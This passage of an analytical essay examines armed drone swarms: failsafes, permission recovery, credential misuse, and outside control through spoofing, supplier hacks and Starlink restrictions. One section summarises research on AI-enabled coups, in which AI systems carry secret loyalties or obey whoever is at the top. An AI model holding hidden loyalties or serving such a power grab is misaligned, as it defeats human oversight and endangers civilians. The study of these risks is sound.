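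Designers can combine the options. For example, a drone might lose permission to attack after ten seconds of silence, circle for two minutes in case the link returns, then make its warhead safe and fly home. This combination would probably suit a loitering munition near a town. For air defenders facing a missile attack, the ten-second limit would be very dangerous, and they might accept a system that keeps firing inside closed airspace after the link fails.

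### Navy boats that stopped, and one that started

US Navy trials of drone boats in 2025 show how such defaults can misfire. The evidence concerns the boats' movement rather than their weapons.

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that used Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 27 November 2025 excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the same report and puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. The idled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

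In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Martin Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to the company, a software fault left several vessels needing a tow and engineers fixed it before testing resumed.

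Idling is a sensible response to commands that a boat cannot accept, and it is safer for a boat than for a quadcopter, which would fall. But a stationary boat can still endanger others. Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that, in a test off California in July, one boat stalled and another struck it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The report does not describe the stall as a failsafe.

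The opposite failure happened on 23 June 2025 in Channel Islands Harbor, California. A support boat was towing a drone boat out of the harbour when the drone boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the drone boat had "received an inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether a person or a technical fault was responsible.

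An unnamed person with direct knowledge later told Reuters that the June and July accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven* that a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomy mode. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the passage.

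In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object. This is a good rule in open water, but a boat on a short towrope can't follow it. The boat sped up, slowed down and swerved, and the captain towing it had no way to take control of it. According to Manson, engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind, and made the boats display their operating mode prominently.

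If Manson's account is right, one person released the boat with one mistaken message, while the person in most danger could not stop it. A design that made the boat hard to release and easy to stop would have done the opposite. The new button makes release harder, but Manson does not say whether towboat captains also gained a way to stop a drone boat. She also writes in her book that the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

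### Getting permission back

When jamming stops, a drone may again meet every condition for an attack, so its software needs a rule for whether permission returns. The rule should depend on how the permission ended. If a commander recalled the drone or the permission expired, somebody with the authority to release weapons must issue a new order, even if the satellite signal is clear again. Restoring permission automatically makes sense only when the drone stopped meeting a technical condition and the human authorisation is still in force.

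*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a paper about software agents rather than weapons, gives a halted system a separate recovery process, which leads only to a state where the system may be able to re-establish its authority. For a drone, this would mean that a restored link lets it ask for permission but doesn't grant it.

In an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a weapon should narrow its permissions immediately when its systems fail, but restore them deliberately. He imagines a loitering munition that loses its datalink and reliable navigation, and correctly narrows its permissions. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software treats recovery as the simple reverse of failure, full permission can return as soon as one reading crosses a threshold.

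He is particularly worried about "permission flapping", in which a weapon keeps gaining and losing permission because its evidence hovers around a threshold. Engineers prevent similar behaviour in thermostats with hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for switching on and off. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a design for a small wheeled robot, lowers the robot's autonomy when a sensor-trust score falls below 0.6 and raises it only when the score exceeds 0.8 and a minimum wait has passed.

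The table below applies those thresholds to a weapon, with invented scores and a ten-second wait.

| Second | Trust score | One threshold, at 0.6 | Lose below 0.6, regain above 0.8 | Regain only after ten seconds above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| 1 | 0.58 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | 0.63 | May attack | Stop | Stop |
| 3 | 0.57 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
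| 4 | 0.82 | May attack | May attack | Stop |
| 5 | 0.59 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 6 onwards | 0.85 | May attack | May attack | Stop until second 16 |

With one threshold, the weapon regains permission three times in six seconds. Using two thresholds prevents one of those recoveries, and adding the waiting period also prevents the brief one at second 4.

The waiting period has some basis in theory. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which is about business software, cites a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse on systems that switch between modes. Such a system can become unstable if it switches too fast, even if every mode is stable on its own. It remains stable if the modes have a common margin of stability and the system stays in each one long enough on average.

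A weapon can't apply that result in both directions, because it must never wait before stopping. The rover design seems flawed here, because it allows no more than two changes of level in any ten seconds, apparently in either direction. If a weapon with the same limit lost permission, regained it and then met a new danger within ten seconds, it might have to delay its second stop. It would be safer to limit only increases in level.

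Oktenli's process for applying his rule has four parts:

1. Designers specify what evidence each kind of action needs. Navigating, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out would have separate requirements, covering matters such as sensor health, target identity, protected sites and the operator's status.
2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. A mandatory failure takes effect at once, but recovery requires evidence that persists, independent confirmation, new operator input, or some combination. One clean camera frame should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted evidence.
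3. The software ties the recovered permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the attack, the old permission no longer applies.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They record what the weapon may do at each moment under jamming, and check whether pulses of interference can make it switch back and forth or regain permission too early.

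He doesn't propose one waiting time for every weapon. A short-range defence against a mass attack would need a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. He says Pentagon policy already contains most of the pieces, including Directive 3000.09's requirement to end an engagement or seek operator input when a weapon can't stay within its limits. But he says it lacks a standard test that tracks a weapon's permissions over time.

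One objection is that an enemy could protect itself by jamming continuously, so that weapons never have permission to attack. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have designers decide beforehand what a weapon may still do under jamming, such as navigate, keep tracking a target, relay data or move to another position. Some types of target might remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while others would require fresh confirmation from outside.

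This shrinks the sanctuary but doesn't abolish it, because a drone that may track a target but not attack it still leaves the target standing. Slow recovery also lets an enemy block attacks with less jamming. Under the ten-second wait in the table, one short pulse every nine seconds could keep the weapon from attacking, provided that each pulse pushed the score below 0.8. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming. He worries that it could restore permission too early, but it could also withhold permission indefinitely. Commanders would have to decide how much lost permission they could tolerate, and a longer wait would make more sense near a town than over empty sea.

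The essay is a proposal and gives no test data. Oktenli's related *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) reports more than 27,000 simulated trials of a recovery program, but lists hardware testing as one of the remaining gaps. The rover project has planned seven experiments of at least thirty trials each, including one that cuts the radio link. According to its project page, the design is complete, but hardware procurement and implementation are still under way.

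## How could one misused credential cause a mass attack?

Oktenli's rules for regaining permission assume that whoever renews it has the right to do so. A swarm's software can check this only through a credential, which is the key, certificate, token or login that shows who may give a command. People can misuse a credential in several ways, and in most of them the login works as designed.

### Four kinds of misuse

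Suppose a captain is authorized to approve drone attacks on howitzers in one stretch of woodland. A thief could use her stolen token to order an attack. The captain could order an unauthorized attack, perhaps on a village she blames for an ambush. She could also start a real attack by accident if she thinks she is in a training exercise but her login also works on the live swarm. Or the general above her, who is authorized to direct every drone in the division, could order an attack on a crowd of protesters.

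| Misuse | What a login check establishes | What else could prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The credential is genuine | Proof that its owner is present, and fast revocation |
| Insider who exceeds their authority | The right person is at the console | Limits on what each user can order |
| Honest mistake with excessive access | The right person is at the console | Narrower access, and separate training and live systems |
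| Unlawful order from a proper superior | The right person is at the console and has the right rank | Somebody who can refuse |

Authentication, the check that a user is who they claim to be, gives only partial protection even against theft. Requiring the captain's fingerprint as well as the token would stop a thief who has only the token, but a thief could still use a console she has left unlocked or force her to log in. In the other three cases, the person giving the wrong order is the authorized user, so a stronger check would not stop it.

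What the login permits matters more when the captain is angry or mistaken. If the drones accept her signature only for attacks on howitzers in the woodland, she cannot attack the village, on purpose or by accident. She could still order an attack on those howitzers during a ceasefire.

Access limits are much weaker against the general, because the army has probably given him permission to attack anywhere in the division's area. Software can check his rank and whether the target is inside that area, but it would struggle to judge whether a crowd is a lawful target. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but that protects the crowd only if the order has to pass through a soldier.

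A thief's credential is also much easier to revoke than a general's. Security staff can cancel a missing token as soon as somebody reports it, and nobody is likely to object. To cancel the general's, somebody must have both the technical power and the courage to defy him. Defying him is hard for staff who report to him. In either case, staff must also recall any drones already carrying signed orders.

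The dockside operator who reportedly released the drone boat in California seems to have made an honest mistake, which a login check would not have stopped.

### An Army network with weak access control

The US Army found a serious case of excessive access in Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril leads work on the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, said in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

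According to the Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could access every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

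Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not address the findings about other companies' applications or about access to the network as a whole. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. Collins (2025) reports that the problems affected an earlier version of the system and that the Army had resolved them. In a later version of the Reuters story, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025), Garciga says that the Army fixed many of the problems within days or weeks but that one application still had vulnerabilities.

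The Army has since expanded the prototype rapidly and tested NGC2 in California in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Officials quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) said security teams continuously scan new software, and every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences during testing.

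The Army may well have fixed most of what Chiulli found, since security officials write such memos about prototypes to get the problems fixed. But the public assurances come from the Army and its contractors. Code scans also do little to reveal that a legitimate user has too much access. Finding that out requires comparing what each user can do with what their job requires.

NGC2 is a data network, and the published passages of the memo do not say that a user could fire a weapon through it. According to Anduril, however, soldiers used it for 26 live howitzer missions during an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. Someone in a howitzer crew might question a strange order before firing. But if an army applied the same access rules to the controls of an armed swarm, any authorised user could order an attack, and investigators would have no record of who had done it.

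### From one command to eighty launches

The harm from a misused credential depends on how many weapons it controls and how long other people take to notice. Suppose one credential controls 200 drones, which launch at 10 a minute. If the commander recalls the swarm after 8 minutes, up to 80 drones will have launched. If each approval covers at most 20 drones, those 20 will launch in the first two minutes, and the other 180 will stay on the ground until somebody approves more.

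The cap works only if the person misusing the credential cannot simply approve another 20:

| Recall after | Launches with no cap | Cap of 20, and somebody else must approve more | Cap of 20, but the same user can approve more at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 minutes | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 20 | 200 |

A mandatory wait between approvals would also help if it were long enough for someone to notice the attack. The software would need to count every launch under the credential, or a thief could split the attack into ten orders of 20 drones each.

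Not every launch ends in a strike, because the recall may reach drones still in the air. If the target is ten minutes' flight away, none of the 80 drones will have arrived when the recall goes out. If it is three minutes away, the 50 drones that left in the first five minutes will have arrived. The cap reduces that number to 20. The cap is therefore most useful when the target is close to the launch site, and a target that close may well be the swarm's own troops.

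Caps also have military drawbacks. A commander who needs 60 drones for a lawful attack would have to get three approvals, and a force defending itself against a mass raid might need all 200 at once. It seems reasonable to set a different cap for each kind of mission and to treat any increase in a cap as a releasing override.

One could object that a swarm has fewer operators, so there are fewer people who might go rogue or lose a token. That is true, but each of them can do more damage. Suppose that every operator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing their access in a given year:

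| Arrangement | Chance of any misuse in a year | Drones misused when it happens | Average drones misused per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 operators with one drone each | About 10% | Almost always one | 0.1 |
| One operator with 100 drones | 0.1% | Up to 100 | Up to 0.1 |

The average is about the same, but armies have long experience with one soldier misusing a weapon and very little with a hundred weapons being misused at once. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also probably too low for the single operator, because a thief who could choose which login to steal would choose that operator's.

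### Why identical weapons fail together

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its power, likely targets, rate of attack, ammunition and reach, and on the delay before somebody intervenes. Scharre argues that armed forces should also consider the total damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at once. A software flaw in one is likely to be in the others, and an enemy who can hack one can probably hack the rest.

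He illustrates damage potential with weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit only one target, so an operator who sees a mistake can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall a Harpy already in the air. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and fired without human approval could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

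In one of Scharre's examples of a shared fault, eight American F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, with no enemy involved. Eight human navigators would hardly all have made the same mistake at the same line of longitude. Scharre thinks the variety among people protects armies against mass failure. Without it, he fears "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side, and he lists hacking as a possible cause.

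Scharre's remedy is to have a human approve each engagement, so that somebody can halt the weapons after the first mistake. This protects well against faulty software but much less well against a misused credential, because the person giving the approvals may be the thief. It would still slow the attack. A thief who needed 30 seconds to approve each target could approve only 16 in eight minutes, compared with 80 launches in the earlier illustration. If several people had to approve different targets, the variety that he values would also help.

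People may also take longer than eight minutes to react. Scharre recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, trained operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Those operators had alarms to alert them to a problem, but an attack ordered with a valid login may look normal on the console until somebody asks why it is happening.

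Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but argues that a rare failure across a whole fleet could still be catastrophic.

### Is an armed swarm a weapon of mass destruction?

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, argues that some swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He means only armed swarms that move and choose targets without human control. Because definitions of the category vary so much, he asks why people treat such weapons as a special case, and compares swarms with them on three grounds:

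- **Degree of harm.** A swarm can grow until it passes any threshold. Ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles could plainly cause mass casualties.
- **Morality.** Weapons of mass destruction can hardly avoid killing civilians. Kallenborn expects that fully autonomous swarms will also be unable to tell civilians from soldiers reliably for the foreseeable future.
- **Method of action.** Swarms use ordinary explosives and bullets, so they differ here from weapons that kill by disease, poison or radiation. He does not think this difference rules them out.

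Ten thousand howitzers could cause mass casualties, as a large drone swarm could, but they would need tens of thousands of soldiers, while a swarm might need only a few people. Kallenborn quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says of autonomous weapons that "you can launch as many as you want". That seems a better reason than size to single swarms out, and it applies to any swarm that a few people can direct. Kallenborn's category excludes swarms whose targets a human approves, but a general who approved an attack on a crowd could kill just as many people with such a swarm.

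Kallenborn also describes several limits on swarms. Small drones depend on batteries and perform poorly in wind, rain and cold. Large swarms are noisy and easy to see. Defenders can use nets, guns, jamming and microwave weapons, and he cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. In one model, eight uncoordinated drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and would probably score four hits, but jamming could cut the number of hits significantly. He concludes that swarms could be highly effective against unprotected people but would be poor substitutes for nuclear deterrents.

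Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, is more alarmed. On a battlefield, software has to tell enemies from camouflaged friends and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, which is still difficult. An attacker who doesn't care which civilians die needs neither ability. Choussat also argues that defences can protect particular sites but would struggle to cover a city. However, he acknowledges that small armed drones usually fly for only about 15 minutes, and that three-quarters of some types never reach their targets. The technologies in his forecast mostly exist separately, and he accepts that somebody would still have to integrate them.

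If three-quarters of the 80 drones in the earlier illustration failed, 20 would reach their targets. With the cap, only five would. Twenty small warheads could kill many people in a crowd, but far fewer than a nuclear weapon could.

These limits constrain someone who has to build a swarm much more than someone who takes control of one. An army has already bought, armed and charged its drones and moved them within range. Its air defences may hold fire when friendly drones turn towards its own troops, so an estimated loss rate of three-quarters could be far too high. The person misusing the credential would be limited mainly by how many drones were ready and how soon somebody noticed.

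Kallenborn, Scharre and Choussat describe no case in which a misused credential set off an armed swarm, and neither do the reports on the Army memo. Kallenborn wrote in 2020 that nobody appeared to have used a true swarm in an attack. His nearest example was an attack by 13 improvised drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia said it had stopped them all, while the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed a missile launcher, which Kallenborn could not confirm. The danger is an inference from how these systems work and from accidents with single vehicles, so any estimate of its likelihood would be mostly guesswork.

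### Orders that soldiers might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers what leaders could do with forces they legitimately control. Seizing power by force has required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, and an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did the soldiers' work and obeyed whoever was at the top, a leader would need far fewer supporters. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that somebody could build secret loyalties into such systems, which would let an outside party direct them without any visible order.

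Refusal has sometimes made a great difference. In August 1991, during the attempted coup in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others. If one operator controls a swarm of 100 drones, there is a 95% chance that the order is carried out. If each drone has its own operator, the chance that at least one person refuses is over 99%, but on average 95 operators still obey, so the refusals would do little to stop the attack directly. They matter mainly because people who refuse can warn the target, alert other commanders, or persuade the operators beside them.

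The assumption that soldiers decide independently is generous, because they share the same briefings and fear of punishment, and armies train them to obey. Many have carried out massacres when ordered to. Scharre notes that people commit deliberate atrocities in war, and a machine would not kill out of anger or revenge. But a machine that obeys every valid order does not protect against a leader who orders an atrocity.

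Attack drones cannot run a ministry or hold an airport for a month, so a coup would still need people. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI far more capable than the software in today's drones. But a plotter may not need to replace the whole army. A small force might be enough if it could kill or frighten off the people most likely to resist in the first few hours, and if other units waited to see who would win.

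One recommendation is to adopt rules that prevent AI systems from helping with a coup. Following a general instruction to refuse unlawful orders would require legal judgement that a swarm's software probably does not have. A simpler rule could still help, such as one that prevents the drones from arming inside their own country's capital, whoever gives the order. But that rule would also prevent them from defending the capital against an invasion, so somebody would need the power to lift it. If the general who commands the drones had that power, he could lift the rule just before ordering an attack on a crowd there.

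## How could an outside party gain control of a swarm?

Unlike the captain, the thief and the general in the earlier examples, an outsider begins without a login that the swarm accepts. The outsider may be an enemy or a supplier of the drones' software, software updates, communications or AI models. An enemy has to break in, but a supplier already has lawful access to part of the system and may be able to change what the drones can do without breaking any rule.

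### Four powers over somebody else's drones

News reports use "hacked" and "hijacked" for at least four different powers, and most of them fall well short of starting an attack.

| Power | What the outsider can do | Possible effect on an armed swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | See what the drones see, or where they are | The target learns that the swarm is looking for it, and moves |
| Disrupt | Stop the drones working, or cut them off from their operator | The attack fails, or continues with nobody able to recall it |
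| Divert | Change where the drones go | Warheads come down in the wrong place |
| Command | Make the weapons attack a target the outsider has chosen | The swarm fights for the outsider |

Commanding the drones is usually the hardest kind of attack, because they have to accept the order as genuine and, in a well-designed system, the order also has to fall within their authorisation. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the drones doesn't need a valid order.

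Diverting a drone and commanding it overlap when the drone is itself the bomb. An outsider who could steer a one-way attack drone accurately into a particular building could harm the people inside without touching its weapon settings. The difference is clearer with a drone that drops bombs, because the bomb stays on its mount until a command releases it.

### What enemies have managed

In December 2008, American forces in Iraq captured a militant whose laptop held video from Predator drones, and the following July they found more on other militants' laptops. The drones had been transmitting the video unencrypted. Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had jammed or taken control of the Predators, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The words "hack" and "breach" in a newspaper headline still led people to imagine militants taking over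 the aircraft and their missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*.

The militants could only watch the Predator video. An Air Force chief said that the interceptions had no significant impact, according to Security Magazine's *Predator Video Intercepts “No Big Deal”* (2010). That seems complacent, since someone who saw his own house in the video would know to leave. The military had known about the weakness for more than a decade but had assumed that its adversaries couldn't exploit it. By the time it decided to encrypt the video, it had to do so across at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations.

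Iran claimed much more in December 2011, when it displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and said its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the aircraft and landed it. A senior American official called the claim "ludicrous" to Fox News. Outside experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* were also deeply sceptical, and said Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. President Obama asked for the drone back, which confirms that it was American but not how Iran got it. Even if Iran's account is true, it diverted only one aircraft, and the RQ-170 was unarmed, so the case could not show that an outside party had gained command of weapons.

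Ukraine has the best-documented record of diverting armed drones in large numbers. On the night of 1 December 2024, Russia launched 110 Shahed attack drones and decoys. According to *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024), Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50 (45%) as "lost", meaning they neither reached their targets nor fell to air defences. Two months earlier, the lost share had been 22%. Some of the 50 lost drones may have broken down, so 45% is better read as an upper limit on the share Ukraine diverted that night.

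Counts from Belarus are more persuasive, because Russia had no obvious reason to send attack drones there. Hajun, an independent monitoring group, counted 9 in July 2024, 27 in September and 151 in November. Belarus scrambled jets to meet them, which suggests that Russia had not warned it. According to UNITED24 Media, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that Ukraine could land Shaheds or push them into Russian or Belarusian airspace.

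The headline of Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) is stronger than its subheading, which describes tricking some Shaheds into landing. Sending a drone into the wrong country takes far less control than choosing the building it hits. But diverted warheads can still kill people, and one of the drones that strayed into Belarus crashed in the town of Kalinkavichy.

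Diversion can also defeat the limit on where the drones may attack. Suppose the howitzer authorisation covers woodland three kilometres wide from west to east, and an enemy makes a drone believe it is two kilometres east of its true position. The drone would then accept targets up to two kilometres west of the woodland and reject most of those inside it. The authorisation's signature, deadline and target class would all remain valid. The enemy would have extended the attack beyond the woodland without sending an order, although the drone would still need to find something there that looked like a howitzer.

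Designers can reduce the risk of an outside party taking control by having drones check their position against stored pictures of the ground, as Russia's V2U does. They can also leave out the radio, as the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did. An enemy then has no control link to seize, but the operators cannot call off an attack.

Russia has made the boldest public claims about taking control of a group of drones, but they conflict. After 13 improvised drones attacked its Syrian bases in January 2018, the defence ministry said its electronic-warfare units had taken control of six and forced them to land, and that three exploded on impact, according to The New Arab. The Jamestown Foundation reports the same statement but describes the units as "disabling" the six. That October, Deputy Defence Minister Alexander Fomin said Russia had hacked all six and landed them safely.

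Fomin also claimed that an American reconnaissance aircraft took manual control of the 13 drones when they reached Russia's jamming, according to DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018). If so, a remote crew steered a group of armed drones in an attack, but Fomin gave no public proof. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* says that the general who gave the ministry's earlier briefing offered no concrete evidence and presented maps of pre-programmed routes. The Pentagon had already denied helping the attackers. At most, the ministry's account supports the claim that Russia brought down six drones, perhaps by diverting them.

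### Breaking in through a supplier

An enemy who can't attack the drones directly may be able to attack the organisation that updates their software. In July 2025 somebody broke into the servers of Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group that makes firmware (built-in software) for consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI. The group's "1001" firmware removes the manufacturer's height and distance limits and no-fly zones so that soldiers can use the drones in combat. More than 400 service centres install it from special laptops. The group claimed that 250,000 drones had been modified by the end of May 2025, but nobody has verified that figure.

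Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the intruders displayed a false message on the laptops and shut down the servers. The group then told the service centres to stop using the laptops. Shakirov estimates that the pause could have held up 500 to 560 drones a day, so a week's stoppage would have delayed up to about 3,900. The attack disrupted the supply of modified drones, but Shakirov notes that the intruders did not seize hundreds or thousands of drones at once.

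The developers said that nobody had altered the firmware. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* quotes them as calling the risk of malicious code "extremely low". They may be right, but they had good reason to reassure their users, and the check that Shakirov describes covered only the firmware installed in the week before the attack.

If the intruders had altered the software, the bad version would have spread slowly, because each centre modified only one or two drones a day, and the first failures might have warned everybody else. A change that stayed hidden until a set date would be much more dangerous, because it could affect every updated drone at once. An army that updates its whole swarm overnight would also lose the protection of slow installation, though it could regain some of it by updating a few drones first and flying them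 for a while.

Ukrainian military intelligence claimed an earlier success against a similar Russian project in February 2024, saying that Russian troops had lost access to their drones, according to Kyiv Post. Shakirov says only that users could not update their controllers through the project's servers. In July 2025, hackers said that their attack on Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, would keep thousands of drones from the front, but the company said it was working normally. The Record could not verify the hackers' account. Both operations, as claimed, disrupted Russian drones or their production, but neither gave the attackers command of a weapon.

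### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

A communications provider can disrupt drones without hacking them. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carry much of Ukraine's military traffic, and Russia also mounted Starlink terminals on attack drones, although American sanctions forbid selling the terminals to Russia. The terminals resisted Ukrainian jamming and let Russian operators steer the drones in real time over long distances.

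In early February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX began blocking every terminal in the country that was not on a list of approved users. UNN's *Musk blocked Starlink terminals for Russian troops*, relaying a report in The Atlantic, says the companies and officials involved set up the software in about a day. Only days after the first measures began, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that no Ukrainian had died in a Starlink-guided drone attack since then, according to Euronews' *SpaceX и Минобороны Украины блокируют доступ России к Starlink* (2026).

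A Ukrainian combat officer said the block also cut communications at two of her own positions (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). An adviser to Fedorov claimed Russian command had collapsed, but according to a Russian military blog, troops still had their radios. A pro-Kremlin blogger conceded that Russia had no real alternative to Starlink for the moment.

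Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Ukraine's drones began to lose their connection to Starshield, the version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. The US Department of Defense manages Starshield, and Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's use of it. Units lost the link at speeds ranging from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning* reports that one Ukrainian corps said it had cancelled missions. The corps also said that its drones kept flying during connection gaps of 10 to 20 seconds but were harder to control.

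Ukraine's defence ministry said the next day that the service worked again at speeds of up to 160 kilometres an hour. That limit is too low for some interceptors, the drones that chase and ram incoming Shaheds. President Zelensky later said the limits had returned and already let some Russian strikes through, according to Deschide.md's *Zelenski*.

The parties that might have ordered the slowdown gave conflicting accounts. The table draws on h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, and on Business Today's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink slowdown in Ukraine*.

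| Who | Account of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed American and Western officials | The White House told the Pentagon to limit the service |
| A senior American official | President Trump never made such a request |
| The White House | A "technical malfunction" |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | The American military or the president decides any limits |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Ukraine kept its access, but had to comply with the terms of service |
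| Zelensky | A political decision |

A deliberate decision seems more likely than a fault, though the public evidence doesn't establish who made it. Kirill Lyukov, who runs drone programmes at a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that ordinary terminals had lost their connection above roughly 70 kilometres an hour since the block on Russian users, and that special military accounts were exempt. Units would have seen much what they reported whether some of those exemptions had stopped working or someone had ordered their removal, but Hegseth's remark about terms of service doesn't fit a fault very well.

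The limits were also poorly suited to what Ukrainian officials believed was their purpose: stopping Ukraine from bombing Russian oil refineries, as Trump wanted. Lyukov pointed out that Starlink does not work for Ukrainian forces over Russian territory, so slowing the service did nothing to prevent those raids. Zelensky said that Ukraine had sought American approval to use it there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. A speed limit also applies equally to drones attacking depots and drones defending homes from Shaheds.

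### Should a supplier be able to stop a weapon?

February's block is the best argument for letting suppliers keep a remote stop, because it cut off an army that had no right to use the service and apparently hindered attacks on civilians. A supplier with a remote stop could also restrain a general who orders an attack on a crowd, since it does not report to him.

October's slowdown is the best argument against giving a supplier the power to stop a country's drones. It came without warning, and neither Germany, which was reportedly paying, nor Ukraine, which was fighting, could prevent it. That power would also attract intruders, because an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could ground a country's drones on the morning of an invasion.

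A supplier that cuts the link may not stop the attack. Many of the gaps that the Ukrainian corps reported would have triggered the ten-second limit in the earlier illustration. But if a swarm were set to continue without a link, the supplier would have cut off the only person who could recall it.

It therefore seems safer for suppliers to refuse service before a mission than to interrupt one in flight. They could block unregistered equipment, decline to renew contracts, and publish the conditions under which they would do either. A state could reasonably demand notice of any other change. But notice would make a supplier's power to stop the swarm useless against a coup, which might be over within a day. To guard against a coup, it would be better to give that power to a second authority inside the state than to a foreign company, provided the plotters did not control that authority too.

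AI companies raise a related problem, because they can control whether their models are available and limit what they will do. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became public in March 2026. Anthropic had signed a defence agreement worth up to $200 million the previous July. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) reports that they disagreed about restrictions on the models' use, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk.

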